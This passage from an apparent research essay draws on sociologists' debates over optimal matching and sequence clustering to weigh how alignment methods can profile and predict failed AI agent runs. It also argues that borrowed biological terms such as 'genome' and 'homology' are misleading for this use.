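Sociologists have argued about most of these issues before. In the 1980s Andrew Abbott was looking for a way to study whole histories rather than single events, and found the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm in a book on sequence comparison. He and his colleagues used it to study the careers of 18th-century German musicians, among other things. The method, which sociologists call optimal matching, gives each insertion, deletion and substitution a weight, and finds the set of changes with the lowest total weight that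 turns one life history into another. Researchers then usually sort the histories into types with a clustering program.

In 2000, Abbott and Tsay reviewed the known studies in *Sequence Analysis and Optimal Matching Methods in Sociology* and concluded that the method had produced interesting results in many areas, especially research on careers. The same journal issue carried two critical replies, Joel Levine's "But What Have You Done for Us Lately?" and Wu (2000), *Some Comments on "Sequence Analysis and Optimal Matching Methods in Sociology"*.

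Halpin says that Levine and Wu thought the method worked in biology because insertions and substitutions resemble what happens to DNA, while nothing similar happens to a career. Wu objected to substituting "never married" for "married", since a married person can't become never-married. Halpin considers this a misreading, because a substitution cost only expresses how different two states are and doesn't imply that anyone moves between them. But he agrees that the costs are worth worrying about because they have "a stark effect" on the results.

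Wu preferred event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment given what has happened so far. For agents, the equivalent would be a model that predicts after every step how likely the run is to fail. Halpin replies that optimal matching is meant to describe and explore, which is less helpful to someone who wants to monitor agents. A profile HMM is closer to what Wu wanted. It gives a probability for every run, so researchers can test it on new data.

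Levine's other warning applies directly to agents. Liao, Bolano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequence analysis* that cluster analysis always produces a typology, even if the data contain no groups. Halpin compared several methods on life histories and found little sign of natural clusters with optimal matching or a form of time warping. A program that sorts failed runs into ten types will likewise return ten types whether or not they exist.

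The criticism led to what *New Life for Old Ideas* calls a "second wave" of methods, which answered it in part:

- **Costs that change over time.** Lesnard calculated transition-based costs separately for each point in the day or career. This requires sequences of equal length on a shared calendar, which agent runs don't have.
- **Costs that depend on context.** Halpin made it cheaper to shorten a long spell in one state than to remove a brief one, and another sociologist, Hollister, made it cheaper to insert a state next to similar ones. Both ideas would suit agents that read many files in a row. Unfortunately, as Halpin shows, the results don't behave like distances: going from A to B by way of C can be shorter than going directly, which is a problem for standard clustering programs.
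- **Distances chosen for the question.** Liao and colleagues recommend deciding first whether order, timing or duration matters. They report that ordinary optimal matching responds mostly to duration and only somewhat to order.

The last finding suggests that aligning raw strings of agent steps may mainly separate agents that read a lot from agents that read a little. Collapsing each run of repeated steps into one symbol should help, since sociologists found that comparing spells (unbroken periods in one state) instead of months made the method more sensitive to order.

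Halpin also found that his results often depended more on how different he assumed the states were than on the algorithm he used. If the same is true of agents, improving the encoding and the substitution scores will probably matter more than the choice of alignment program.

### Alignment without evolution

There is still a good pragmatic case for using alignment, because it compares ordered data and doesn't need the sequences to have evolved. Lesnard points out that coding theorists developed edit distance to handle errors in transmitted messages, and that others have used it for speech and birdsong. In his view, it succeeded in biology because biologists adapted the edit costs to their material and their questions. His history is a little too simple, since Needleman and Wunsch wrote their algorithm specifically for proteins.

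On this view, a profile of failed runs is justified if it predicts failure in held-out systems that share neither a base model nor a harness with the training runs. The penalties and letters may be arbitrary, but poor choices should lead to poor predictions. Statistical significance doesn't depend on evolution either, because a null model of agent runs only has to describe how agents normally behave.

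This defence limits what a match can show, though. A biologist can infer a common ancestor from a good match, and from that a likely structure and function. Someone who aligns agent runs can conclude only that a new run resembles earlier ones that failed. The match doesn't explain the resemblance, so it can't show whether to change the model, the harness or the task.

Some of the borrowed vocabulary hides this difference:

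- **Genome.** A genome is something an organism inherits and uses to build itself. The strings that Deng calls genomes are records of what an agent did on one occasion. A model's weights would be a better comparison, since fine-tuned models inherit them and they help produce the behaviour.
- **Gene and DNA.** *PhyloLM* (2024), an earlier attempt at a family tree of models, refers to sets of "genes" for code and mathematics. Laufer and colleagues treat metadata as DNA, while acknowledging that the analogy is imperfect. A developer can change a model's licence without changing anything the model does.
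- **Homology.** This word claims common descent, which an alignment of agent runs can't establish. "Similarity" is accurate and makes no claim about the cause.

"Alignment", "profile" and "motif" are safer terms than "family" because they describe a method or a recurring pattern. Readers may take a "family" of similar failures to mean that the agents are related.
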